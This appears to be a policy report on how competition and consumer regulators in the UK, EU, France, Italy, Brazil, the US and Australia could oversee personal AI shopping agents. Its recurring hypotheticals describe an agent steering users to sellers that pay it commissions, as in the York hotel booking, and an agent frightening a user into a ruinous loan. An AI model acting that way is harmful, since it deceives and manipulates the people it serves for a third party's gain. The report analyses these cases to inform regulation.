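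The EU's AI Act offers a stronger incentive. It requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI systems. A company that follows the agreed plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what happens during the test. The CMA has no comparable scheme for shopping agents. If it created one, it could check agents for steering before consumers used them.

### Advice to shoppers

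Regulators can also advise consumers directly, without the supplier's cooperation. Australia's ACCC published advice to shoppers in November 2026. When Muse launched, the CMA and the ICO jointly advised consumers to start with an agent's most limited mode and check whether each permission covers one task or continues indefinitely.

Such advice can prevent some expensive mistakes. A user who makes her agent ask before every purchase will notice if it is about to buy the wrong lawnmower. But no setting will show her the offers the agent passed over. Advice also tends to reach careful people first, who may need it least.

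### Delayed launches in the EU

Companies have repeatedly delayed or changed products in the EU without a formal order. Google postponed its Bard chatbot there in June 2023, after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received a detailed briefing or a risk assessment. Google launched Bard there a month later with clearer information and more controls for users, and agreed to report back to the regulator after three months. Meta kept its social network Threads out of the EU for five months that year, citing regulatory uncertainty, and then let Europeans browse it without creating a profile. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after their American release and blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay.

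In these cases, the companies had specific duties from the first day. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires a company to assess the risks before it starts any high-risk use of personal data, and to consult the regulator if it can't reduce them enough. A regulator can ask for that assessment and object if it is missing or poor. Consumer law does not require a supplier to write down in advance how commissions might affect its agent, so the CMA has no equivalent document to ask for.

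A duty to assess risks does not guarantee that a regulator will act in time. In October 2023, the ICO provisionally found that Snap had failed to properly assess the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot it had already given to millions of British Snapchat users. The chatbot remained available throughout the case, which the ICO closed in May 2024 after Snap produced a better assessment.

### How well does negotiation work?

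Negotiation is quick and cheap. The CMA obtained changes to Muse's terms within weeks, without having to prove that the old ones were unfair, and the new terms applied to every British user from launch. A formal case might have taken years, while millions of people used the product on the original terms.

But regulators can negotiate only if they know about a launch and the company is willing to talk. The company also controls the timetable. If it approaches them a few weeks before launch, they have time to read a contract but not to run a proper test. The CMA's threat to act later is also weaker before launch, since it has no complaints or logs that point to a breach.

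Private talks also leave little for anyone else to learn from. OpenAI opened Dots to British users eight days after Muse arrived, but the CMA had published no list of the terms Meta had changed, so OpenAI could not check its own contract against one. The CMA normally does publish formal undertakings when a company signs them. Secrecy can hide the fact that a regulator has settled for too little or demanded more than the law requires. The public learned that Meta had declined the FCA's test because an official mentioned it on a panel.

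In talks before a launch, regulators can also review the text shown to users more easily than the agent's behaviour. A lawyer can read an agent's terms and sign-up screens in a day and suggest better wording, but testing whether a commission sways the agent takes far longer. The FCA's offer was the only known request to Meta before the launch that would have tested Muse's behaviour. Developers test AI models for dangerous abilities before release, but those tests aren't designed to check whether an agent picks the cheaper product.

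### Should agents need approval?

A licensing system for agents would solve some of these problems, since suppliers would have to cooperate. But it would delay products that help people. If an agent saves each of a million users £5 a month on their bills, a six-month review would cost them £30 million in lost savings. Large companies could wait for a licence more easily than start-ups could, so licensing might leave consumers with fewer agents to choose from. And because suppliers update their agents so often, a regulator would have to review each important change or accept that its approval applied to an outdated version.

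The British government is also unlikely to welcome a new barrier. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, the ministers Liz Kendall and Peter Kyle asked 19 regulators to publish plans for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year.

The case against approval is strongest for ordinary shopping, where a bad choice usually costs little and the buyer can often return the product. It is weaker for pensions and loans, where one mistake can be expensive and hard to reverse, and the FCA's authorisation rules already cover much of this area. Banks want the government to go further. FintecDaily quotes David Postings, head of the trade body UK Finance, calling for clear rules on liability before suppliers' business models become entrenched.

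As a milder alternative to a licence, Parliament could require suppliers of personal AI agents to notify regulators two or three months before a launch or major update, and to explain briefly who pays the supplier and how the agent ranks offers. This would give regulators time to ask questions, but not the power to block the product. With that much notice, the FCA might have been able to prepare its test of Muse, although Meta could still have refused to take part.

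## What does a market study achieve?

When the CMA negotiated with Meta over Muse, it depended largely on what Meta chose to tell it. In a market study, the CMA can demand information from every important company in a market at once. It can start a study without a complaint or a suspicion, which is useful for AI agents because users rarely notice when an agent steers them.

### Five kinds of inquiry

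Competition and consumer agencies run such inquiries under different names and with different powers.

| Inquiry | Power to demand information | Time limit | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK market study | Documents, data and witnesses, backed by fines | 12 months | Recommendations, an enforcement case or a market investigation |
| UK market investigation | The same | 18 months, or 24 in special cases | Binding orders, including the sale of part of a company |
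| French opinion | Requests to firms and hearings, with much of the evidence volunteered | None | Recommendations to ministers, firms and other agencies |
| FTC study under section 6(b) | Written answers and documents, enforceable in court | None | A report, advice to Congress or an enforcement case |
| Australian ministerial inquiry | Documents, data and witnesses, backed by penalties | Set by the minister | Recommendations to the government |

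Only the British market investigation can end in orders. The CMA has to show that a feature of the market restricts competition, but not that any firm broke the law. After investigating retail banking, it made the largest banks let customers share their account data with other companies' apps. Its predecessor made the airport operator BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. A market study often comes first, and the CMA must announce within six months whether it proposes a market investigation.

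A company that ignores the CMA's questions in either kind of inquiry risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, plus a daily penalty until it answers. The FTC can enforce its questions in court. It needs approval from the White House budget office to send the same questions to ten or more companies, so it usually picks nine or fewer. The ACCC needs a minister to order or approve an inquiry before it can use its compulsory powers.

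Agencies often begin with softer methods than a market study. The CMA's March 2026 paper on agents, for example, was research. According to the G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025), Canada's Competition Bureau consulted the public on pricing algorithms, and the European Commission asked for contributions on generative AI and then held a workshop. These exercises are quick, but companies decide what information to hand over.

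### The French inquiry into agents

The Autorité de la concurrence told the Assemblée nationale that it has had a general power to issue opinions since its creation in 2009. It used this power on 8 January 2026 to open an inquiry into AI agents on its own initiative. A public consultation ran from 29 January to 6 March and drew about 40 responses. Officials also questioned companies, ministries and foreign competition agencies. The Autorité heard Google, OpenAI, the retailer Cdiscount, the travel site Skyscanner and others on 10 June, and adopted Opinion 26-A-05 on 17 July.

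The Autorité de la concurrence left the relationship between agents and search engines out of the inquiry. It also said it was not judging whether any company had broken competition law.

Its most quoted finding is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the worldwide sector in May 2026. The Autorité took this figure from an article on the French technology site 01net, which reported estimates by the research company Sensor Tower. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Nolan, 2026) gives the individual shares as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and about 10.3% for Claude.

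These are shares of the people who use AI assistants each month, according to Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). Someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month counts as much as someone whose agent does all her shopping. The Autorité defines "AI agent" broadly, to include ordinary chatbots, so the figures show that a few companies have most of the users, but not who will control shopping by agent. In an abuse of dominance case, an agency would first have to define the market, and it would probably also want data on sales and usage. Even the leader's position was changing, as ChatGPT's share had just fallen below half for the first time.

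### Easy to enter, hard to grow

The Autorité found that launching an agent is fairly easy. A start-up can rent a model from a larger company or run one that anyone can download. Amazon's cloud service offers more than 100 models and Google's more than 200. But a start-up that rents a model depends on a supplier that can raise the price or change the model, and may also be its competitor.

Growing is much harder, mainly because the largest technology companies already have the users. Google can have Gemini preinstalled on Android, which more than seven in ten French smartphone owners use. Microsoft puts Copilot into Word and Excel, and Meta puts its assistant into WhatsApp. A company with many users also collects more data on what they ask for and whether the answers satisfy them, which it can use to improve the product.

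Several other barriers add to this advantage:

- An agent that has learned its user's habits is hard to leave. Anthropic and Google let people import what another assistant knows about them, but the import works by asking the old assistant for a summary, and its supplier could instruct it to refuse.
- Running an agent is expensive. A task with many steps can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as an ordinary one.
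- Many people do not want to hand over the purchase. In a survey by Fevad, the French online retail federation, 57% said they wanted to keep full control.
- Most shops' websites are hard for agents to read. The Autorité repeats an estimate that fewer than 1% of web pages in France would let an agent reliably recommend a product. This comes from Mirakl, which published it while launching a product to solve the problem, so it may be too gloomy.

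OpenAI and Anthropic overcame these barriers without owning a phone system or an office suite. Many people use several assistants and, unlike with a social network, they don't benefit directly when their friends choose the same one. The Autorité acknowledges all of this, but worries that a new company trying to do the same would face competitors that have already built agents into the products people use every day.

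### Agents as middlemen

Agents still send French shopping sites less than 5% of their visitors, but some companies told the Autorité that the share could approach 25% by 2030. Shops fear they will come to depend on agents for customers and will no longer see what those customers looked at before buying.

For users, the more important concern is the small number of offers an agent presents. A search engine typically shows ten links on its first page, whereas an agent may propose only a few products. Users can ask for more, but they have to think of it. The Autorité de la concurrence points out that they can't tell whether the selection serves their interests or the platform's. This is the same problem as in the York hotel booking, although the Autorité treats it mainly as a danger to competing sellers.

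Suppliers assured the Autorité that advertising runs on a separate system and cannot affect an agent's answers. The Autorité reached no such conclusion about other commercial partnerships, the kind of deal most likely to cause steering. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition authority closes consultation on inquiry into competitive functioning*, the consultation had asked how agents are paid. But the opinion's chapter on suppliers' revenue covers subscriptions, usage fees and advertising, and has no figures for commissions on sales.

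The Autorité also describes a risk in repeat purchases. Suppose an agent picks a brand of coffee because of a commission and then reorders it every month. The user keeps paying for that first choice and may never hear of a cheaper coffee that goes on sale later. Some companies feared that sellers' agents might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The Autorité thought this was not yet a realistic danger because agents had too little freedom to negotiate.

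### Two sets of rules for shopping by agent

An agent needs a standard way to read a shop's catalogue, fill a basket and pay. Without one, every shop would have to build a separate connection for every agent. Two such standards, or protocols, are competing.

Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol in January 2026 with partners including Shopify, Walmart, Carrefour and Visa. To use it, a shop places a file on its website listing what it can do, such as the services and payment methods it offers, and any compatible agent can read the file. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published in September 2025, requires a shop to apply to join, send in its catalogue regularly and set up connections for orders and payment.

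Both are open source, so anyone can inspect and use the code. They could help small shops, which would reach many agents through one connection. But the companies that responded to the French consultation worried about who would control the rules. If one company could decide which information a shop must supply or which payment services qualify, it could disadvantage sellers before any agent compares their prices. An investigator who examined only the agent's choices would miss these sellers.

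### What the Autorité recommended

The Autorité made six recommendations:

1. Public authorities should fully apply existing law, try guidance before new rules, and make any new rules at EU level.
2. Competition agencies should watch large companies' investments in rival agent suppliers, users' freedom to choose an agent other than the default, and the factors that determine what agents recommend.
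3. The European Commission should consider bringing the cloud marketplaces that distribute AI models under the DMA.
4. Authorities should educate users, enforce consumer law, run technical experiments on agents and coordinate better.
5. Companies should let competing agents work with their services and let users take their data to another agent.
6. The standards for shopping by agent should stay open, and no dominant company should control them.

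None of these is binding. Only the second and fourth come close to addressing whether an agent serves its user, and the fourth leaves consumer law to the government directorate that enforces it. The Autorité did not propose a duty of loyalty or a ban on commissions. Most respondents wanted the law to stay as it is, which is unsurprising because many of them would have to comply with any new rules.

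The third recommendation shows how slowly such advice can take effect. In its June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the Autorité had already asked the Commission to consider this. Two years later, the Commission had reached a preliminary view on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services but had not designated any AI service under the DMA, so the Autorité asked again.

Malloch, Green and Rudra, lawyers at Linklaters, defend the cautious approach, arguing that agencies can learn about a new technology and alert companies to the risks without stifling innovation. But they observe that each wave of AI has arrived faster than regulators expected. The Autorité's opinion was less than eight weeks old when Meta launched Muse in the United States.

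### Seven years from study to rules in the UK

The British study of online platforms and digital advertising is probably the best example of an inquiry that changed the law. The CMA opened it in July 2019 and published its final report a year later. The CMA found that Google had paid about £1.2 billion in 2019 to be the default search engine on British phones and browsers, most of it to Apple. It needed its compulsory powers to discover this, because public sources did not contain enough information.

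The CMA decided not to open a market investigation. It recommended that Parliament create a new regulator with the power to set rules for the most powerful platforms. The rest took much longer than the study:

- Parliament passed the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act in May 2024, almost four years after the report.
- The new powers took effect in January 2025, and the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in search that October.
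- The CMA imposed its first conduct requirements in June 2026, including rules on publishers' content in Google's AI answers.

The first binding rules came almost seven years after the study began. The study took only one of those years. Most of the delay came from governments and Parliament, which had to deal with a pandemic and several changes of prime minister.

The study clearly influenced the Act. The CMA had proposed a code built around fair trading, open choices, and trust and transparency, and Parliament adopted nearly the same three objectives. But a panel led by the economist Jason Furman had recommended a digital markets regulator, and the term "strategic market status", in March 2019, before the study began. The study supplied evidence for an idea that already had support in government.

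A market investigation might have been faster. If the CMA had opened one in July 2020, it would have had to report by July 2022 and could have made orders by spring 2023, three years before the first conduct requirements. But orders from a market investigation are harder to adapt when products change, and companies can challenge the process in court. Apple's challenge to the CMA's investigation of mobile browsers delayed it by about ten months. That investigation ended in March 2025 without any orders, and the CMA left the problems it had found to be dealt with under its new powers over designated firms.

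### A longer wait in Australia

The Australian government directed the ACCC to study digital platforms in December 2017. The ACCC's final report in 2019 contained 23 recommendations and led to a 2021 law that pressed Google and Facebook to pay news publishers. The government also ordered a second inquiry, in which the ACCC reported every six months from 2020 to 2025.

In 2022, the ACCC used one of these reports to recommend binding codes for the largest platforms and a general ban on unfair trading practices. Parliament had enacted neither by the time the inquiry ended in March 2025, more than seven years after the first inquiry began. The ACCC had good evidence, but its recommendations also needed a government willing to legislate.

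The inquiries gave the ACCC some help with enforcement. During the first inquiry, it was also investigating what Google told Android users about location data. It sued Google in 2019 and won a A$60 million penalty in 2022. But it had to bring that case under ordinary consumer law and prove it separately from the inquiry.

### What American companies had to disclose

In January 2024, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, a degree of control or exclusivity. The AI developers had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that these terms could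 make it harder for developers to switch and for competitors to get computing power.

The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Competition agencies in the UK and the EU reviewed several such partnerships under their merger rules and, as Malloch and colleagues note, cleared them all without conditions. Still, the FTC had made public the kinds of terms in these contracts. The same method could show whether sellers pay the suppliers of agents, and on what terms.

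The FTC's study of companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or confidant, is closer to the problem of manipulation. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character Technologies, to explain how they make money from users' engagement, how they test for harm to children and teenagers, and what they do with personal conversations. Almost the same questions would apply to personal AI agents.

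The most visible early change came about seven weeks after the FTC's orders, when Character Technologies announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company mentioned questions from regulators among its reasons, but it was also facing lawsuits from parents, so it is hard to tell how much the FTC influenced the decision.

These studies have no deadline, so they can also take years. The FTC demanded information from nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024. A report on AI agents that took as long would probably describe products that were largely out of use.

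### What a study of agents could deliver

No agency has yet published evidence on how much sellers pay the suppliers of agents, or on whether the payments change what users buy. This evidence matters most for loyalty, and a market study could get it. The CMA could demand contracts, prompts and logs from Meta, OpenAI and their competitors and then compare the companies, which it could not do by investigating only one supplier.

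Even if Parliament never acted, the study's published definition of steering, and a standard way to measure it, would let consumer groups test agents and help the CMA show what a careful supplier should have known. If the study found that disclosure made no difference to what people bought, that would strengthen the case for a legal duty of loyalty. If it found little steering, Parliament could avoid imposing unnecessary rules on a useful product. The CMA would have to leave some evidence out of its report, though, because the law restricts publishing commercial secrets.

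However, the CMA could not use a market study to declare the supplier liable, fine it or order it to refund the guest in York. To do any of those things, the CMA would have to open a separate case and prove a breach, even if the study had already found the contract with the Crown.

A market study opened in December 2026 could take until December 2027, whereas Meta got 10 million people to set up Muse in about six weeks. If the CMA learned in the third month of the study that an agent was sending its users to overpriced hotels, it could not use the study to stop this. It would need a temporary order in a separate case, or the supplier's agreement to change the agent.

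## How quickly can a regulator impose a temporary order?

A market study of AI agents could take a year and end without an order, and an abuse of dominance case usually takes longer. Interim measures, or temporary orders, can bind a company sooner because the agency doesn't have to prove a breach first. In the best recent example, Italy, Brazil and the EU all issued temporary orders against Meta's policy of closing WhatsApp to rival AI assistants. The fastest order took about ten weeks and the slowest almost eight months.

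### The EU's test

Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the law that governs how the European Commission enforces competition rules, sets two conditions for a temporary order. First, the Commission must find an infringement "at first sight", meaning that the early evidence points to a breach, though it may later clear the company. Second, the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

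Harm is irreparable if a final decision could not undo it. A court can order a dominant platform to repay a start-up it overcharged, but a ruling four years later won't bring back a start-up that closed because the platform cut it off from its customers.

### Why the Commission rarely used this power

Before the WhatsApp case, the Commission had used Article 8 only once. In October 2019, less than four months after opening its investigation, it ordered the American chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in its contracts with six major customers. (The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) misdates this order to 2009.) Broadcom later settled by promising to suspend such clauses for seven years (PPC Land, 2026). According to the law firm Steptoe, the Broadcom decision established that the harm need not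 be immediate, so the Commission can act against damage that builds up gradually.

An earlier defeat probably made the Commission cautious. In 2001, under older rules, it ordered the data company IMS Health to license the structure it used for pharmaceutical sales data to its competitors. A court suspended the order within months because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and did not think the harm was irreparable. The Commission eventually withdrew the order. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) suggests that this experience is partly why the Commission did not attempt another temporary order for nearly two decades.

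The researcher Carla Farinhas gives another reason, summarised in Tech Policy Press' *WhatsApp as a stress test for interim measures*. Regulation 1/2003 took effect as competition agencies were starting to demand more economic evidence of a practice's effects, and that demand discouraged early intervention.

The procedure is also slow. The Commission has to let the company see the file, reply in writing and defend itself at a hearing, much as it would before a final decision. In *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*, Norton Rose Fulbright expected the Commission to propose a shorter procedure when it revises the regulation, but not a test that is much easier to meet.

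### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Businesses connect their software to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. An airline, for example, can use it to send boarding passes. AI companies used it to let people message ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot or Perplexity like any other contact. Smaller companies relied on it heavily. Two of them, Luzia and Zapia, offered assistants that could manage a calendar, schedule messages and make bookings, which is close to what personal AI agents do.

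On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban AI companies from the interface if AI was the main service they offered through it. The airline could still use AI to answer customers' questions, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT. The ban applied to newcomers immediately and to existing assistants from 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in WhatsApp.

Meta argued that the chatbots put a heavy load on its systems and paid nothing. Gomes (2026), who handled Meta's appeal at Brazil's competition agency, CADE, explains in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* why they paid nothing. Meta charges businesses for marketing messages, order updates and login codes, but not for customer service. When a user writes to a business, the business can reply for free for 24 hours, and each new message from the user restarts the 24 hours. Meta expected companies that used this free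 service to send paid messages as well. Chatbots mostly sent replies, so they could hold long conversations without paying.

This is a reasonable argument for charging heavy users, but a weaker one for removing every competitor while Meta AI stays. CADE's investigators made a similar point when they said a total ban seemed disproportionate and asked whether Meta could have solved the problem while restricting competition less.

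### How the Commission reached its order

The Commission needed several steps to issue the order:

- On 4 December 2025, it opened an investigation.
- On 9 February 2026, it sent Meta its objections and announced that it intended to impose interim measures.
- On 4 March, Meta readmitted rival assistants but charged them a fee.
- On 15 April, the Commission sent further objections, which said the fee had the same effect as the ban.
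- On 5 May, it held a hearing.
- On 9 June, it ordered Meta to restore free access.

The order came 237 days after Meta announced the ban and 187 days after the investigation opened. Meta's fee probably added to the delay, because the Commission had to object to this new policy and hear Meta's defence of it. A company can therefore slow even an urgent case by changing its conduct partway through.

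The Commission found that Meta had, at first sight, been dominant in messaging apps across the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. It treated the ban as a refusal of access to infrastructure that Meta had built for other companies and previously opened to them. A dominant company that has never shared its infrastructure usually has to do so only if competitors can't manage without it, but Steptoe explains that abuse is easier to prove when the company withdraws access it has already given. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* relies on the EU Court of Justice's *Android Auto* judgment, which limits a dominant company's freedom to keep others off a platform built for them to use. Steptoe still expects the main case to depend partly on whether assistants need WhatsApp, since people can also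 reach them through apps and websites.

The Commission argued that the case was urgent because newcomers to the market for AI assistants could still challenge large companies. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, warned in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market could tip towards one company before the investigation ended. She also said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

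A fee for each message costs a chatbot provider far more than it costs a shop. If Meta charged 5 cents, a shop that sends a customer three messages about a delivery would pay 15 cents. A provider whose chatbot answers the same customer 20 times a day would pay $30 a month, which is more than many people pay for a subscription.

### What the order requires

The Commission gave Meta five working days, until 16 June, to restore the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission makes its final decision or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta defies it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the fine could reach $20 billion and the daily penalties about $27 million.

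Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for. That is partly true, since the order doesn't distinguish between OpenAI and a start-up with ten employees. But other businesses could also use the free customer service messages.

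The Commission published the full decision on 20 October 2026. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified the ban, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

It is less clear how well the order has worked. Steptoe noted after the deadline that nobody had publicly confirmed whether Meta had restored access. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May, and the case is pending. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend an order, so Meta has to comply unless the court suspends it. A court did suspend the order in the IMS Health case, but that order forced a company to share something it had kept to itself, whereas Ribera stressed that Meta only has to return to what it was doing before.

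The Commission could not use the DMA's own power to impose interim measures, even though Meta is a gatekeeper, because that power applies only when a gatekeeper appears to have broken one of the DMA's specific rules. Steptoe found no rule that fitted. For example, the DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with other messaging services, but an AI assistant is not a messaging service. The broader ban on abuse of dominance did cover the problem, which legislators had not foreseen.

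### Italy and Brazil acted faster

| | Date of order | Days after Meta announced the ban | What Meta did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 22 December 2025 | 68 | Readmitted rivals but charged them |
| Brazil | 12 January 2026 | 89 | Got a court to suspend the order, and later charged rivals |
| EU | 9 June 2026 | 237 | Appealed |

Italy's AGCM had a head start because it had been investigating since July 2025 how Meta built Meta AI into WhatsApp. According to the Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025), it extended that case to the new terms on 25 November and began the procedure for interim measures the same day. Meta had a week to submit its arguments. The AGCM issued its order on 22 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms*, 27 days after starting the procedure. It announced the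 order two days later, when existing assistants had not yet lost access.

Meta called the Italian decision "fundamentally flawed", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Meta then exempted users with Italian phone numbers from the ban but introduced a charge for AI companies that served them, so the AGCM had protected access within weeks, though not free access. The Commission had initially left Italy out of its own case to avoid duplicating the AGCM's work, but added Italy in April when it objected to the fee.

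In Brazil, Luzia and Zapia complained to CADE on 21 November, and its investigators issued an order 52 days later. Brazilian law sets a slightly easier test to meet than the EU's, since it covers harm that is difficult to repair as well as irreparable harm. The order came three days before the ban was due to apply to existing assistants. The order also barred Meta from introducing other terms with similar effects.

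But a federal court soon suspended the order at Meta's request. A judge lifted the suspension several weeks later, on 3 March, and CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order the next day.

Meta also tried charging in Brazil, by treating the chatbots' replies as marketing messages. CADE ruled in April that this breached the order, because assistants had not paid for access before. It upheld a fine of 250,000 reais (roughly $50,000) a day until Meta complied. Meta takes in that much about every eight seconds, so the fine alone is unlikely to worry it, although ignoring a regulator for long would carry other risks.

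The Commission was much slower than the other two agencies, but its order explicitly addressed the fee and carried far larger penalties. Agencies that act first can expect the company to look for a way around the order. An order that sets the price of access, or bans other measures with the same effect, makes this harder.

### Temporary orders under other laws

Other competition and consumer laws have different tests for urgency, and some of them suit AI agents better.

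| Law | Who makes the order | Main test for urgency |
|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | European Commission | Serious and irreparable harm to competition |
| French competition law | Autorité de la concurrence | Serious and immediate harm to the economy, a sector, consumers or the complainant |
| EU consumer law | National authorities or courts | Serious harm to the collective interests of consumers |
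| UK competition law | CMA | Significant damage to particular people or businesses, or the public interest |
| UK digital markets law | CMA | The same, or a risk that later enforcement would be less effective |
| UK consumer law | A court | A need to stop the conduct immediately |
| US consumer and competition law | A federal court | The public interest, given the FTC's chances of winning |

The Autorité uses temporary orders more readily than the Commission. In April 2020, it ordered Google to negotiate payments with news publishers, and in 2021 it fined the company €500 million for failing to comply properly. But the Autorité can't impose a temporary order simply because an agent misleads people.

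Italy's AGCM can suspend an unfair commercial practice as well as an abuse of dominance. In March 2020, it used its consumer powers to block a website selling an antiviral drug as a treatment for the coronavirus. A national authority with similar powers could act against an agent's supplier without showing that the supplier was dominant.

In Britain, the CMA can issue a temporary order itself in a competition case. Parliament eased the test for this in 2014, when it replaced "serious, irreparable damage" with "significant damage". The CMA can also issue a temporary order against a company with strategic market status if it reasonably suspects that the company has broken a conduct requirement. Both powers can protect a group of consumers from damage. Oddly, in an ordinary consumer case, the CMA can now decide on its own that a company broke the law and fine it, but still has to ask a court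 for a temporary order. The court must consider that the CMA would be likely to get a final order and that it is expedient to stop the conduct at once.

The FTC has to go to court for a temporary order in both competition and consumer cases. It can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, sometimes without warning the company, and then for a preliminary injunction that lasts while the case continues. Judges can act within days when the evidence is strong. In Operation AI Comply, the FTC persuaded courts to halt the three businesses that promised easy income from online shops. The supplier of a popular agent would have more lawyers than those businesses and a product that mostly works, so a judge would probably want more evidence. Australia's ACCC also has to ask a court for a temporary order.

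A regulator outside competition and consumer law has already stopped an AI product quickly. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer information and more controls for users. The authority relied on privacy law and did not have to assess the quality of ChatGPT's advice.

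### Could a temporary order stop a disloyal agent?

The WhatsApp orders protected AI companies' access to users. This may help users indirectly, because someone with a disloyal agent can switch only if others are available. But none of the three agencies examined whether Meta AI, ChatGPT or Luzia gave honest advice, and a readmitted assistant is free to steer its users.

The Commission would struggle to use Article 8 against the agent in the York example, which booked the Crown because it paid a larger commission. The Commission would first have to show that the supplier was dominant and had apparently abused its position. It would then have to show irreparable harm to competition, but the Bell would probably survive losing a few bookings, and a court could later compensate the guests. The Commission would have a better case if a dominant platform's agent bought only from the platform's own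 shop and drove other shops out of business. An order to stop would protect those shops and, as a side effect, make the agent more loyal to its users.

Manipulation fits Article 8 even less well. An agent that frightens a user into taking out a ruinous loan may cause them lasting harm without affecting competition between lenders.

Consumer law covers this kind of harm, so a British court could in principle order the York agent's supplier to stop steering while the CMA investigates. The difficulty is getting evidence early enough. Meta published its ban, and the companies it hurt complained within weeks, but a secret commission might prompt no complaints, and the CMA might need months to gather enough evidence to convince a judge. It could move faster if a former employee leaked the system prompt, or if the supplier advertised "always your best deal" and test purchases disproved the claim.

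The regulator would also have to decide what to order. Meta could return to its old terms, but an agent may never have had a loyal version to return to. Switching the whole agent off would hurt people who rely on it to pay bills or manage appointments. Brazilian law calls the damage that a temporary order might itself do "reverse" danger. The regulator could limit this damage by ordering the supplier to delete an instruction about paying partners, or to stop the agent from bringing up financial products unprompted. If the bias came from training, the supplier might need weeks to correct it, and the only order that worked immediately might be to stop the agent from booking hotels.

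## Can conduct requirements for dominant platforms reach AI agents?

A conduct requirement can last for years, whereas a temporary order lasts only until an agency finishes its case. If a requirement barred an agent's supplier from favouring sellers that pay commission, the CMA could enforce it without proving that the supplier had misled anyone. In June 2026, the CMA imposed a requirement on Google Search that comes close to this. But it can impose such requirements only on companies with entrenched power, and the best-known personal AI agents are only a few months old.

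### How the CMA designates a company

Before it can write any rules, the CMA has to designate the company as having strategic market status. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 restricts this to companies with a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) explains the rest of the test. The CMA must identify a digital activity linked to the UK, such as general search, and show two things about the company's position in it:

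- The company has substantial and entrenched market power. The CMA has to look at least five years ahead and consider the changes it can foresee, but it need not prove that the power will definitely last that long.
- The company has a position of strategic significance. This means that it is very large in the activity, that many other firms use it to do business, that it could extend its power to other activities, or that it can strongly influence how other firms behave. One of the four is enough.

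The CMA can designate a firm without defining a market, which it would have to do in an abuse of dominance case. It has nine months to decide, and a designation normally lasts five years. Designation is not a finding of wrongdoing and imposes no rules by itself.

### How the CMA writes a rule

Each conduct requirement must serve at least one of three purposes:

- Fair dealing means that the company treats its users fairly and on reasonable terms.
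- Open choices means that users can choose freely and easily between the company and its competitors.
- Trust and transparency means that users have the information they need to make informed decisions about dealing with the company.

"Users" includes businesses, such as a hotel that depends on Google to bring it guests.

The rule must also be a type the Act lists. For example, the CMA can stop a company from discriminating between users, or require it to present options in a way that lets users decide in their own best interests. The list does not include a general duty of loyalty.

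The CMA then has to consult the public, consider the likely benefits to consumers and show that the rule is proportionate. Google argued that the CMA had underestimated the costs of the rule on search rankings and overestimated its benefits. The CMA answered in its decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), that an increase of less than 0.01% in the value of Google's general search would be enough to cover the rule's costs.

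A company that breaks a requirement risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or about $40 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. It can defend itself by showing that its conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm to competition and that there was no other way to achieve those benefits. A supplier might argue, for example, that commissions keep its agent free.

### The EU's fixed list

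The DMA applies its fixed list of rules to ten kinds of service, including search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets two thresholds:

- Its EU turnover was at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or its market value was at least €75 billion in the last year.
- One of its listed services has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

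The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of these figures, but it has to carry out a market investigation first.

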